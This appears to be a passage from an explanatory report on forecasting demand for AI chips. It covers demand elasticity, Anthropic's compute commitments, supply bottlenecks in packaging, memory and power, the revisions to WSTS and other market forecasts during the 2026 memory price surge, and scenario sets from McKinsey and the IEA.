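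In workload models, the number of chips needed is proportional to the calculations per token, so halving that figure halves the forecast. Critics of the AI boom have often argued on this basis that more efficient AI will need fewer chips. The usual reply is that cheaper AI will attract so much extra use that total demand for chips rises. This is known as the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

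Either can happen, depending on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly use responds to price. Suppose the computing needed per task, c, falls and the price falls in proportion. Then:

Tasks ∝ c^(−ε)

Chips ∝ tasks × c = c^(1−ε)

Demand for chips rises if ε is greater than 1 and falls if it is less than 1. If the cost of a task drops to a tenth and ε is 0.7, people do five times as many tasks and need half as many chips. If ε is 1.3, they do 20 times as many tasks and need twice as many chips. The formula assumes that AI companies pass on the whole saving. If they keep part of it as profit, use grows less. The formula also covers only serving, not training. A laboratory that learns to train more cheaply may train a bigger model on the same chips.

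In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model at a much lower price. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion of market value, as investors worried that more efficient models would reduce demand for its chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox to argue that greater efficiency would instead increase the use of AI.

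Chip sales rose after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so investors who sold Nvidia shares because they expected efficiency to shrink the market soon were wrong. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's sales of data-centre computing products averaged $26 billion a quarter in the fiscal year that ended that month and $37 billion over the next three quarters. The first of those three quarters is poor evidence, because customers had ordered the chips before R1 came out. But growth continued through 2026, long after customers had time to cancel orders.

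This does not show that ε is greater than 1, because elasticity describes what happens when only the price changes, and much else changed too. Companies released agents and reasoning models that use many more tokens per task, and models became good enough for work that people would not have given them before at any price. Also, in a shortage, a fall in demand shortens the queue before it reduces sales.

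Growth from new products can inflate estimates of ε. Coignion and colleagues cite Google figures of 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, a 330-fold rise. If Google used ten times as much computing to process them, a figure chosen purely for illustration, computing per token would have fallen 33-fold. Crediting all the extra use to lower prices would then give an ε of about 1.7 (ln 330 ÷ ln 33). Some of the growth surely came from new products, so the true figure would be lower, possibly below 1.

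The video model also cannot show whether cheaper video would lead people to make more of it, because the model contains no prices and growth in use is an assumption in both of its scenarios. If use and video quality stay at 2026 levels, better chips and software cut the GPU fleet to about half by 2030. If the number of videos grows 12.8-fold and the videos also get longer and sharper, the fleet grows 44-fold.

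A forecaster who lowers the estimate of computing per task therefore also has to estimate how the number of tasks will change. Leaving that number unchanged assumes that ε is zero, which is the most pessimistic assumption for chip sales and seems very unlikely for a product this new.

### Purchases that rest on revenue forecasts

Even a perfect model of user demand would not predict a given year's chip sales, because AI companies reserve computing capacity before the users arrive. How much they reserve depends on their own revenue forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the difficulty on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026.

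Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of about $10 billion. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build and reserve, so the company had to decide early how much of that growth to plan for. Amodei said that if it bought $1 trillion a year of computing and revenue reached only $800 billion, or reached $1 trillion a year late, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. He therefore planned for hundreds of billions and accepted that Anthropic might have to turn customers away.

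Amodei also gave a simplified model of an AI company's finances. The company spends $100 billion a year on computing, half for serving customers and half for training. Customers pay $150 billion, so the company makes a profit of $50 billion. If demand is lower than expected, researchers get the spare chips and the company loses money. If demand is higher, researchers get fewer chips and profit rises. The number of chips is the same in all three cases, so a laboratory's hardware in any one year depends on the demand it expected a year or two earlier, and a fall in users' demand may not affect chip orders until the next round of contracts.

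In December 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei had said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, meaning that it expects growth to be higher about nine times in ten. A standard rule for stocking goods before demand is known gives an idea of what this implies. The best quantity to buy is at the percentile

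cost of a shortage ÷ (cost of a shortage + cost of a surplus)

where both costs are per unit. Stopping at the 10th percentile makes sense if a surplus unit costs nine times as much as a missing one. That seems plausible when a surplus can bankrupt the company. It also means that if Anthropic's forecasts are well calibrated, its orders will usually understate its eventual demand.

Anthropic's revenue later exceeded the trend that Amodei had considered too risky to rely on. Tenfold growth from $10 billion implies an annual rate of about $42 billion by mid-August. Actual third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). In a November 2026 survey that Patience describes, 62% of companies using Anthropic's Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous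 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT.

Under Amodei's simplified model, such a large underestimate should have produced a healthy profit. Instead, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term computing. The model treats the number of chips as fixed for the year, but Anthropic could evidently get more at short notice if it was willing to pay.

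His caution about 2027 still looks sensible. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, which means that revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. That is equivalent to growing 4.6-fold in a year, less than half the old rate. If it continued throughout 2027, annualised revenue would rise from about $100 billion to about $460 billion, and a company that had committed to $1 trillion of computing would be bankrupt.

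Anthropic's November share-sale filing nonetheless lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with some running to 2045. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic has to pay for some of this capacity even if it goes unused. But Kahn (2026) writes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can often cut their use with little or no notice. In June 2026 the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come.

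Suppliers base their own forecasts on these plans. 22V Research (2026) reports that Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips, expects 5 gigawatts of demand from Anthropic in 2027 and 10 gigawatts in 2028. A forecast of Broadcom's sales for those years therefore depends partly on how many businesses will pay for Claude.

Some of the contracts may also fail for reasons unrelated to demand. Patience notes that Anthropic may cancel a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which missed a lease deadline, and that up to $44.6 billion with another supplier, Nscale, depends on financing that Nscale has yet to find. If both failed, almost $80 billion of commitments would disappear, even though Anthropic's customers would want as much computing as before.

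## Forecasting from supply limits and prices

When buyers want more accelerators than the industry can make, sales are limited by how many the factories can produce. A forecaster can then estimate sales by counting parts instead of users and tasks.

### The scarcest input sets the output

Every accelerator needs dies, packaging and memory, and it needs power before it can do any work. Extra supplies of three of these are useless without the fourth, so output is the smallest of four numbers:

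Working accelerators = min(chips from wafers, chips from packaging, chips from memory, chips from power)

Each number comes from a simple division or multiplication:

Chips from wafers = wafers × good dies per wafer ÷ dies per chip × y

Chips from packaging = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × y

Chips from memory = gigabytes available ÷ gigabytes per chip × y

Chips from power = power available ÷ power per chip

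Here y is the share of packages that work. It appears in the wafer, packaging and memory formulas because a failed package usually ruins the dies and memory inside it. It is not in the power formula because only working chips go into data centres. Packaging capacity is also measured in wafers, because TSMC assembles the packages on 12-inch wafers.

In this invented quarter, 95% of packages work:

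| Input | Supply | Needed per chip | Chips possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 60,000 wafers with 40 good dies each | 2 dies | 1,140,000 |
| Packaging | 60,000 wafers with room for 15 packages each | 1 package | 855,000 |
| Memory | 288 million gigabytes | 288 gigabytes | 950,000 |
| Power | 2.2 gigawatts | 2 kilowatts | 1,100,000 |

Packaging limits output to 855,000 chips. If the packaging company expands by 50%, it could package 1.28 million chips, but output rises only 11%, to 950,000, because memory runs out. If the memory makers then expand by 50% as well, output rises to 1.1 million, 29% above the original level, before power runs out.

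A new chip design can also move the bottleneck. If the next chip carries 384 gigabytes of memory and supplies stay as they were in the table, there is only enough memory for 712,500 chips, so output falls by 17%.

The method predicts sales only while demand exceeds supply. In the first example, if buyers wanted 1.5 million chips and then cut back to 1 million, sales would still be 855,000, and a forecaster tracking only factory output would not notice the drop in demand.

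### Estimating the real limits

Companies publish few of these inputs, so Epoch AI's dataset on accelerator parts relies on estimates. For logic wafers, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from its most advanced processes by an assumed price per wafer. It assumes $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer, with a range of $17,000 to $22,000. Because of that price range alone, its estimate of TSMC's output of these wafers in the last quarter of 2025 runs from 364,000 to 471,000. For HBM, Epoch AI mostly divides one supplier's revenue by that supplier's estimated market share, then checks the results against annual totals of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

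To estimate usage, it multiplies the number of chips made for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon by the parts in each chip. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and their share fell to 83–86% for the rest of 2025. Their share of HBM rose from about 64% in the last quarter of 2024 to 97% a year later, making memory the bottleneck instead of packaging. HBM use rose partly because Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 in the H100.

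Supply that the four designers did not use was not necessarily spare. More than a third of the HBM made in late 2024 went elsewhere, which Epoch AI connects with Chinese companies stockpiling before US export controls took effect. The designers used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic wafers in 2025, but phone makers and others wanted the rest. AI companies can outbid those buyers up to a point, so wafers are a softer limit than packaging or HBM. TSMC's plan for another 3-nanometre plant suggests that wafers have become scarcer since.

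Epoch AI runs the calculation many times, drawing each input from its plausible range. For 2025 as a whole, HBM use exceeded supply in about 5% of runs, and CoWoS use did so in almost none. For the first quarter alone, CoWoS use exceeded supply in a meaningful share of runs. The annual figures are therefore more reliable than the quarterly ones, and the exact quarter in which a bottleneck moved is uncertain.

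### The packaging forecasts

An August 2023 forecast reviewed by Bajarin put the industry's CoWoS packaging capacity at about 15,000 wafers a month, rising to 25,000–30,000 in 2025. The forecaster thought packaging was unlikely to still be a serious bottleneck after 2024.

Later forecasts of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2025 rose steeply, then fell slightly. In 2024, Chen and Shen's *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025* attributed its figure to industry sources, while analysts at DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, expected capacity to pass 65,000 by the end of 2025. A January 2025 model put year-end capacity above 80,000, and SemiMedia's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity to reach 75,000 wafers/month by end-2025* (2025) gave 75,000–80,000. By August 2025, DIGITIMES projected 65,000–75,000.

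TSMC does not disclose the true figure, but Epoch AI estimates that it was about 66,000 at the end of 2025, up from 39,000 a year earlier. By that estimate, the outcome was 2.2 to 2.6 times the August 2023 forecast and about 0.8 times the January 2025 model's figure. Bajarin compares the August 2023 forecast with the January 2025 model and gets a ratio of 2.7 to 3.2, which probably overstates the miss because TSMC does not seem to have reached the model's 80,000.

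The 66,000 figure for actual capacity may be partly a late forecast that nobody corrected, which makes it weaker evidence. Epoch AI interpolates between analysts' year-end figures, and its range for the end of 2025 is the same 65,000–75,000 that DIGITIMES had projected in August. Chip sales are a better check. Epoch AI's estimates of the number of chips made imply that the four designers used about 560,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, or 47,000 a month, so the 2023 forecast was much too low whatever TSMC's exact capacity was.

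Bajarin thinks forecasters expected designs that join several dies in one package to arrive later than they did. A more general problem is that TSMC builds more packaging capacity when customers ask for it. Its capacity was 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and more than quadrupled in two years. A supply forecast two years ahead therefore contains a demand forecast, even if it is only implicit.

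The August 2023 forecaster was wrong about capacity by a factor of two, but only a few months off on when the bottleneck would ease. The shortage later returned. In June 2026 TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, relayed investors' estimates that CoWoS supply was about 20% short of demand and would still be 10% short at the end of the year. The investors expected TSMC's capacity to reach 120,000–140,000 wafers a month in 2026. Less than a year earlier, DIGITIMES had projected around 100,000.

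### Four forecasts of the same year

A count of wafers or chips leaves out prices, which changed much more than volumes in 2026. The best record of this comes from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a non-profit organisation of chip companies that collects their sales figures. It forecasts the whole chip market, including chips for phones and cars, every spring and autumn. Comparing these dated editions, called vintages, for one target year shows how the forecast changed.

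The successive forecasts for 2026 start with WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Continues Strong Growth Through 2026* (2025), and the latest figures come from EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026).

| Vintage | Total, $ billion | Memory | Everything else | Provisional outcome ratio for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 761 | 215 | 546 | 2.37 |
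| August 2025 | 800 | – | – | 2.25 |
| Autumn 2025 | 975 | 295 | 681 | 1.85 |
| Spring 2026 | 1,511 | 804 | 707 | 1.19 |
| August 2026 | 1,655 | 925 | 730 | 1.09 |
| Autumn 2026 | 1,803 | 1,023 | 780 | – |

As WSTS explained in 2025, its August update replaces the second-quarter forecast with actual sales and keeps the growth assumptions for later quarters, so the August figures are not new forecasts.

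The ratios use the autumn 2026 forecast as the outcome, although the year is not over. WSTS reports sales of $702 billion in the first half, and *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (Chen, 2026) reports $517.7 billion in the third quarter. Together these make up about two-thirds of the forecast $1.80 trillion. Reaching the forecast requires fourth-quarter sales of $583 billion, 13% more than in the third. If sales stay level, the total will be $1.74 trillion and the ratio for the autumn 2025 vintage will be 1.78 instead of 1.85. Sales over the first nine months already exceed that vintage's full-year forecast by 25%.

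Memory accounts for most of the miss. The forecast total rose by $828 billion between WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025) and the autumn 2026 vintage, and memory contributed $728 billion of that, or 88%. The outcome ratio is 3.5 for memory alone and 1.15 for everything else. Memory made up 95% of the increase in the six months before WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026), but 75% of the increase since then, as forecasts for logic chips, the category that covers most accelerators, rose too.

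Other forecasters made a similar mistake. TechInsights' *McClean Report February 2026* (2026) forecast that the market would grow 26% to $1.05 trillion. Three months later, the same firm's *CPL Biweekly Update* (2026) raised this to 67% growth and $1.42 trillion. In April 2026, Gartner and IDC forecast non-memory sales of $687 billion and $693.5 billion, a difference of only 1% (IDC, 2026). Both figures were close to WSTS's forecast from the previous autumn.

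### Separating price from volume

Revenue growth is price growth multiplied by volume growth. WSTS does not publish the two separately for memory, but Gartner (2026) gave enough detail in April to split them roughly. It forecast that memory revenue would grow by a factor of 2.93 in 2026, from $216 billion to $633 billion. It also forecast that prices would rise by 125% for DRAM, the working memory also used to make HBM, and by 234% for NAND flash, which stores data.

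To combine the two price rises, a forecaster needs to know how much of the revenue came from each. The growth rates in Gartner's August forecast imply that DRAM made up about 73% of memory revenue in 2025. Then:

Price growth = 0.73 × 2.25 + 0.27 × 3.34 = 2.54

Volume growth = 2.93 ÷ 2.54 = 1.15

At 2025 prices, memory revenue would have grown by about 15%, to $249 billion. A forecaster who estimated volume perfectly but assumed prices would not change would therefore have missed Gartner's figure by a factor of 2.5. In the latest WSTS forecast, memory revenue is 4.4 times its 2025 level, which implies that average prices nearly quadruple if volumes grow by 15%.

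Some of this increase may come from a change in what people buy. HBM costs far more per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM, so the average price rises with HBM's share, even if no product becomes more expensive. But most of the increase seems to come from higher prices for the same products. Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Matsuoka (2026), *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*. DRAM revenue rose 81% in the same quarter, to $97 billion, according to Cortex Advisory's *Grading 7 Semiconductor Predictions 6 Months Later*, so suppliers are unlikely to have shipped much more memory than in the quarter before.

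Prices can move this far because supply is nearly fixed in the short run and some buyers will pay almost anything. A cloud company with a finished building and no memory for its servers loses more by waiting than by overpaying. If ε is again the price elasticity of demand, the price at which demand shrinks to match supply is:

New price ÷ old price = (demand at the old price ÷ supply)^(1/ε)

With an illustrative elasticity of 0.1, the price rises to 2.6 times its original level if buyers want 10% more than suppliers can make, and to four times if they want 15% more. An error of five percentage points in demand would be an excellent result for a volume forecast, but here it makes the revenue forecast wrong by more than half.

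Bajarin's firm, Creative Strategies, made this type of error when it modelled chip output from factory capacity but, as Bajarin admits, underestimated how far suppliers could raise prices. The firm now expects the number of chips sold to grow by 25–30% between 2025 and 2028, while the average price rises nearly 185% and revenue about 260%. That average covers everything from accelerators to the cheapest components, so its rise also reflects a shift towards expensive chips.

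The distinction matters for forecasts of AI hardware demand in dollars. If a cloud company has a fixed budget and memory prices double, it buys fewer accelerators. A forecaster who sees the company spend its full budget could easily conclude, wrongly, that the original forecast of chip purchases was right.

### Why 2024 and 2025 looked better

WSTS had done fairly well until then. The table compares the forecasts it made each autumn for the following year, starting with WSTS (2023).

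| Target year | Forecast, $ billion | Actual, $ billion | Ratio, total | Ratio, memory | Ratio, everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 588 | 631 | 1.07 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| 2025 | 697 | 796 | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| 2026 | 975 | 1,803 (latest forecast) | 1.85 | 3.47 | 1.15 |

The memory forecast for 2025 is approximate, because WSTS gave only a growth rate. The memory forecasts were more than 20% too low in both earlier years, but memory was only about a quarter of the market, so these errors had little effect on the total forecasts. In 2026 memory is 57% of the market. Excluding memory, the 2026 forecast was hardly less accurate than the 2025 forecast.

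Other forecasters had similar results. Gartner (2024) forecast $717 billion for 2025 and later counted $809 billion, a ratio of 1.13. A January 2024 model that Bajarin reviewed was 2% too high for 2024. Its ratio for 2025 was 1.11, slightly better than WSTS's, even though WSTS had almost another year of information.

A long-range forecast can be close in its first year and far off in its second. A public model from 2024 forecast DRAM and NAND revenue of about $206 billion in 2025 and $214 billion in both 2026 and 2027. Actual memory sales in 2025 were $230 billion, 12% above the forecast. For 2026, the provisional ratio of actual to forecast sales is 4.8.

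Bajarin's replacement figure for 2026 memory sales, published in July, was $550–570 billion, little more than half of what WSTS now expects. Yet the firm's forecast for the entire chip market, $1.79 trillion, almost exactly matches the latest WSTS total, so the two must disagree by roughly $450 billion about non-memory chips. Different definitions could explain part of that gap, but the matching totals are poor evidence that the forecasts for each part of the market are right.

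### How forecasters missed the shortage

Most memory forecasters expected the usual cycle, in which scarcity leads suppliers to expand, too much capacity arrives and prices collapse. The most recent collapse was in 2023, when memory prices fell by nearly half, according to Gartner's *Forecast Analysis* (2024), which forecast a rise of almost 50% in 2024. The 2024 long-range model assumed that revenue would level off once prices returned to normal.

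Goldman Sachs applied the same reasoning to HBM in July 2025. According to Cortex Advisory, the bank cut its estimate of the 2026 HBM market by 13%, from about $51 billion, because it expected new supply to push prices down by a double-digit percentage. Cortex Advisory grades this as a clear miss, citing operating margins of 72% at SK Hynix and 69% at Micron and a jump in DRAM revenue. Those figures show that the expected glut had not arrived, but they cover much more than HBM, so they do not fully establish what happened to HBM prices.

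Looking mainly at HBM may have been the larger mistake. HBM was a $35 billion market in 2025, about 15% of memory sales. Tripling in 2026 would add $70 billion, less than a tenth of the $793 billion increase that WSTS now forecasts for memory, so most of the increase must come from ordinary memory. Bajarin explains that HBM took factory capacity from other DRAM while AI servers needed more of that DRAM, and more flash storage, around each accelerator. A model that treated HBM as a separate product would have missed both effects.

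Suppliers could not respond quickly. Matsuoka expects meaningful new factory capacity only in 2027–2028, and after their losses in 2023, memory makers had good reason not to build early.

Some analysts predicted the shortage. In late 2025, TrendForce warned that demand for server memory and HBM would crowd out other products and produce a longer boom than usual. Cortex Advisory concludes from seven graded predictions that the industry was systematically too cautious. The WSTS record is consistent with that conclusion, but the predictions are weak evidence for it because they were hand-picked and cover a single boom.

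### What the next forecasts disagree about

Forecasts of memory revenue for 2027 differ by a factor of two:

| Forecast | Memory in 2026, $ billion | Memory in 2027, $ billion | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, April 2026 | 633 | 748 | 18% |
| WSTS, spring 2026 | 804 | 1,062 | 32% |
| Bajarin, July 2026 | 550–570 | 800–850 | about 47% |
| Gartner, August 2026 | 837 | 1,076 | 28% |
| WSTS, autumn 2026 | 1,023 | over 1,500 | about 50% |

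Much of the disagreement comes from different starting points. Gartner's August forecast, made before the third-quarter figures came out, puts the whole chip market at $1.94 trillion in 2027, but third-quarter sales were already running at an annual rate of $2.07 trillion. The newest WSTS forecast for 2027 is much higher, at $2.60 trillion, or 44% growth. If the fourth quarter of 2026 turns out as WSTS expects, sales will enter 2027 at an annual rate of $2.33 trillion, and reaching $2.60 trillion will take only another 11%. The WSTS forecast mostly requires that prices do not fall.

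Forecasters disagree about when they will. In April, Gartner expected no meaningful relief until late 2027, and in August it still expected a tight market that year, despite new capacity. But the Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027, according to *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall* (Chiang, 2026). Sigmaintell also expects the market to keep growing through 2028 and says it may shrink in 2029.

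Matsuoka models two cases. In the first, memory prices return to normal from 2028. In the second, the shortage lasts until 2030, as SK Hynix's leadership has warned it could. By 2030, training a leading model costs $18 billion in the first case and $38 billion in the second, a difference large enough to change what AI companies can afford.

New supply is coming. SEMI (2026), a chip industry association, reports that sales of chip-making equipment were 45% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, though this covers equipment for every kind of chip. The effect on prices depends on how much memory AI systems need by the time the new capacity opens. Long contracts may also slow any fall in prices. Cortex Advisory reports that HBM suppliers have signed fixed-price deals lasting three to five years, but a customer with a cheaper alternative has a strong incentive to renegotiate.

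Memory revenue could change far more than volume plausibly could. Suppose memory volumes grow by 15% in each of 2026, 2027 and 2028, and prices return to their 2025 level by 2028. Suppliers would then ship 32% more memory in 2028 than in 2026 but earn about $350 billion from it, roughly a third of what WSTS expects them to earn this year.

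## Building a set of scenarios

Memory prices may return to normal in 2028 or stay high until 2030, and a single forecast has to assume one or the other. A scenario set describes several futures, so the planner can work out how a decision would fare in each.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, made the scenario method known in the 1950s with imagined accounts of how a nuclear war might start, since there were no past nuclear wars from which to extend a trend. Around 1970 Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Shell, adapted the idea for business. His team described a future in which oil producers raised prices sharply, which they did in 1973. The team aimed to prepare managers for such a change, not to predict its date. *Scenario Planning in Organizations*, a textbook, still gives the main benefit as getting managers to accept that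 the future is uncertain and plan for it.

Planners have since developed many versions. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) lists 23 techniques in eight categories. The steps below follow the Shell tradition, which is probably the most common in business.

### From a decision to four futures

The planner starts with a decision and a date. For example, a hypothetical power company must decide in 2027 whether to build a 2-gigawatt gas plant that would open in 2032 and supply data centres. Data centres use 1 gigawatt of the company's power today, and it could supply them with up to 3 gigawatts without the new plant.

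The planner next lists the driving forces, meaning anything that could change the answer: how much people use AI, how much work chips do per watt, interest rates, local opposition, the price of gas. Some are fairly predictable and others matter little to this plant, so the planner keeps only the two or three that are both very uncertain and very important. In this case, those are the amount of AI work, which might grow 5-fold or 20-fold by 2032, and the work done per watt, which might double or quadruple.

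Those two forces combine into four scenarios. To quantify each one, the planner multiplies today's 1 gigawatt by the growth in work and divides by the growth in work per watt.

| Future | Growth in AI work | Growth in work per watt | Power wanted | Power supplied | New plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationing | 20 times | 2 times | 10 GW | 5 GW | Fully used |
| Boom | 20 times | 4 times | 5 GW | 5 GW | Fully used |
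| Slow growth | 5 times | 2 times | 2.5 GW | 2.5 GW | Not needed |
| Glut | 5 times | 4 times | 1.25 GW | 1.25 GW | Not needed |

The first row shows why the planner has to check scenarios for consistency. Even with the new plant, the company can supply only 5 gigawatts, so a scenario with 10 gigawatts of cheap power could not happen. In the first row, power is scarce and expensive, and some data centres go elsewhere.

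The company needs the plant in two of the four scenarios, so the exercise does not settle the decision. It does suggest another option, which is to pay a deposit for the turbines in 2027 and decide in 2029 whether to complete the order.

For that, the company needs early signs that it can observe by 2029 and that would differ between the futures. Signed contracts with a penalty for cancelling would be a better sign than requests for grid connections. The consulting firm McKinsey estimates that US requests add up to nine times the new data-centre demand in its middle scenario for 2030, partly because developers request connections for the same project in several places. According to McKinsey's *Powering AI* (2026), requests to one Ohio utility fell from 30 gigawatts to 5.6 after the utility introduced a special tariff for large customers.

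Real scenario sets need more inputs. McKinsey modelled the UK's computing needs to 2035 for the British government, and its technology ministry published the method (DSIT, 2025). To estimate business use, McKinsey forecast each industry's spending on AI and converted it to watts using the running cost per watt. For consumers, it multiplied the number of daily chatbot interactions by the computing each one takes. For the years after 2030, each scenario mostly extends earlier growth rates or follows global estimates.

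Pairing each demand scenario with each supply scenario gives nine combinations. McKinsey expects medium demand and base supply, which would put British demand at 6.3 gigawatts in 2030 and supply at 3.3. A chipmaker that forecast British sales from the demand scenario alone would expect almost twice as much installed equipment as the country could run.

### McKinsey's three cases for 2030

McKinsey's *The cost of compute* (April 2025) contains probably the best-known set of scenarios for AI data centres. Each scenario gives the AI capacity added worldwide from 2025 to 2030 and its cost. The bank MUFG reproduces McKinsey's cost breakdown in its chart *AI Capex Demands Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025).

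| | Constrained | Middle | Accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capacity added | 78 GW | 125 GW | 205 GW |
| Data-centre infrastructure | $1.0 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| Computing equipment | $2.6 trillion | $3.3 trillion | $4.7 trillion |
| Power generation and transmission | $0.2 trillion | $0.3 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| Total (rounded) | $3.7 trillion | $5.2 trillion | $7.9 trillion |
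| Total per added gigawatt | $47 billion | $42 billion | $39 billion |

McKinsey mostly converts gigawatts into dollars by multiplying by a fixed cost. Infrastructure works out at about $12.8 billion per added gigawatt in all three cases, and McKinsey assumes $2.2–3.2 billion per gigawatt for power. But computing equipment costs $33 billion per added gigawatt in the constrained case and $23 billion in the accelerated one, probably because McKinsey also assumes that accelerators are replaced every four years, including those that existed before 2025. A straight line through the three cases gives about $16.5 billion of equipment per added gigawatt, plus $1.3 trillion that is spent regardless of how much capacity is added. A chipmaker would therefore lose proportionally less revenue in the constrained case than a construction company would.

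McKinsey explains the differences between its cases only in general terms. It says demand depends on whether businesses get real value from AI and on how efficient chips and models become. Supply-chain problems, technological disruption and geopolitics slow construction in the constrained case and ease in the accelerated one. The article gives no adoption rate or efficiency figure for any case, so readers cannot tell which assumption produces the 127-gigawatt gap between the highest and lowest cases.

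The constrained case also combines causes that have opposite implications for chip manufacturers. A chip shortage that limits building to 78 gigawatts would make chips expensive and give manufacturers reason to expand, whereas better software would leave chips plentiful and give them reason to hold back, so these ought to be separate scenarios. McKinsey may have seen little need to separate them because it expected efficiency gains to make little difference in the long run. It noted that DeepSeek had reported cutting training costs by a factor of about 18 and serving costs by a factor of about 36 compared with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but thought that extra experiments and training would use up the savings.

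Even the constrained case amounts to building at the 2025 pace through 2030. Its total of 78 gigawatts includes the capacity added during 2025, so it covers six years and averages 13 gigawatts a year, the same as McKinsey's middle case has for 2025. The bottom of the range therefore doesn't include the slump that a buyer of shares in a chip company might expect to find there.

Spending since then has run ahead of the middle case. The largest technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), and Nvidia has cited expectations of almost $800 billion for 2026 and $1.3 trillion for 2027. If spending then stayed at $1.3 trillion a year, five companies would spend $6.4 trillion by 2030. Not all of that would go on data centres, but McKinsey's middle case projects only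 $6.7 trillion for all the world's data centres, including $1.5 trillion for work other than AI. IT Brew's *Is $7 trillion really the magic number* reported that in 2025 the chief executive of Applied Digital, a data-centre company, thought this total was "on the high end" because of the difficulty of building and finding power.

Physical growth in 2025 was closer to the middle case. In McKinsey's *Data center demands*, AI capacity grows 42% that year, adding 13 gigawatts to reach 44. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

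The gap between spending and gigawatts has at least two likely causes. Companies pay for some equipment and buildings long before they switch them on, and equipment has become more expensive. If every price rose by 25%, the middle case would cost $6.5 trillion even with no extra chips.

But the middle case may be too low in gigawatts as well. It assumes that yearly additions grow from 13 gigawatts in 2025 to 31 in 2030, or about 19% a year, whereas Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026. Both rates can be right only if a gigawatt of chips costs far more than it did or many of the chips don't yet have power.

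A newer forecast, Gartner (2026), implies about the same growth as McKinsey's middle case, although its total for 2030 is closer to the accelerated case. It expects the world's data centres to need 290 gigawatts in 2030, compared with 219 in McKinsey's middle case and about 300 in the accelerated one, if both cases include the same capacity for non-AI work. Gartner's total grows 2.8-fold from 104 gigawatts in 2025, and McKinsey's middle case grows 2.7-fold from 82, so the two firms disagree mainly about how much capacity already exists.

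### The IEA's four cases

The IEA published its own set of scenarios in April 2025, in the report *Energy and AI*. The report forecasts electricity use by all data centres, not only those for AI. In the Base Case, use rises from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030. The chapter *Energy demand from AI* gives results to 2035 for the Base Case and three other scenarios.

| Case | Main assumptions | Electricity use in 2035 |
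|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption, stronger supply chains, more flexible siting and power supply | Over 1,700 TWh |
| Base | Industry projections of server shipments, adjusted for supply limits | About 1,200 TWh (implied) |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI services as in Base, with better software, chips and buildings | About 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, local bottlenecks, tight supply chains | About 700 TWh, level after 2030 |

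The IEA's cases are easier to tell apart than McKinsey's because they separate efficiency from slow adoption. The High Efficiency case changes only one assumption, so it is a sensitivity test, while Lift-Off and Headwinds each change several at once.

A chipmaker can't use the IEA's scenarios directly to forecast chip demand. If data centres in the High Efficiency case save power by running more efficient software, they need fewer chips, but if they save it by using chips that draw less power, they may buy as many as before. The IEA also starts from the server industry's own sales projections, so using its scenarios to check a hardware forecast would be partly circular.

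In its 2026 update, the IEA estimated that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and projected 950 for 2030, almost the same as its earlier projection. Consumption grew 17% in 2025, which the agency described as in line with its projections. This only weakly supports the Base Case, because the four cases diverge little in one year.

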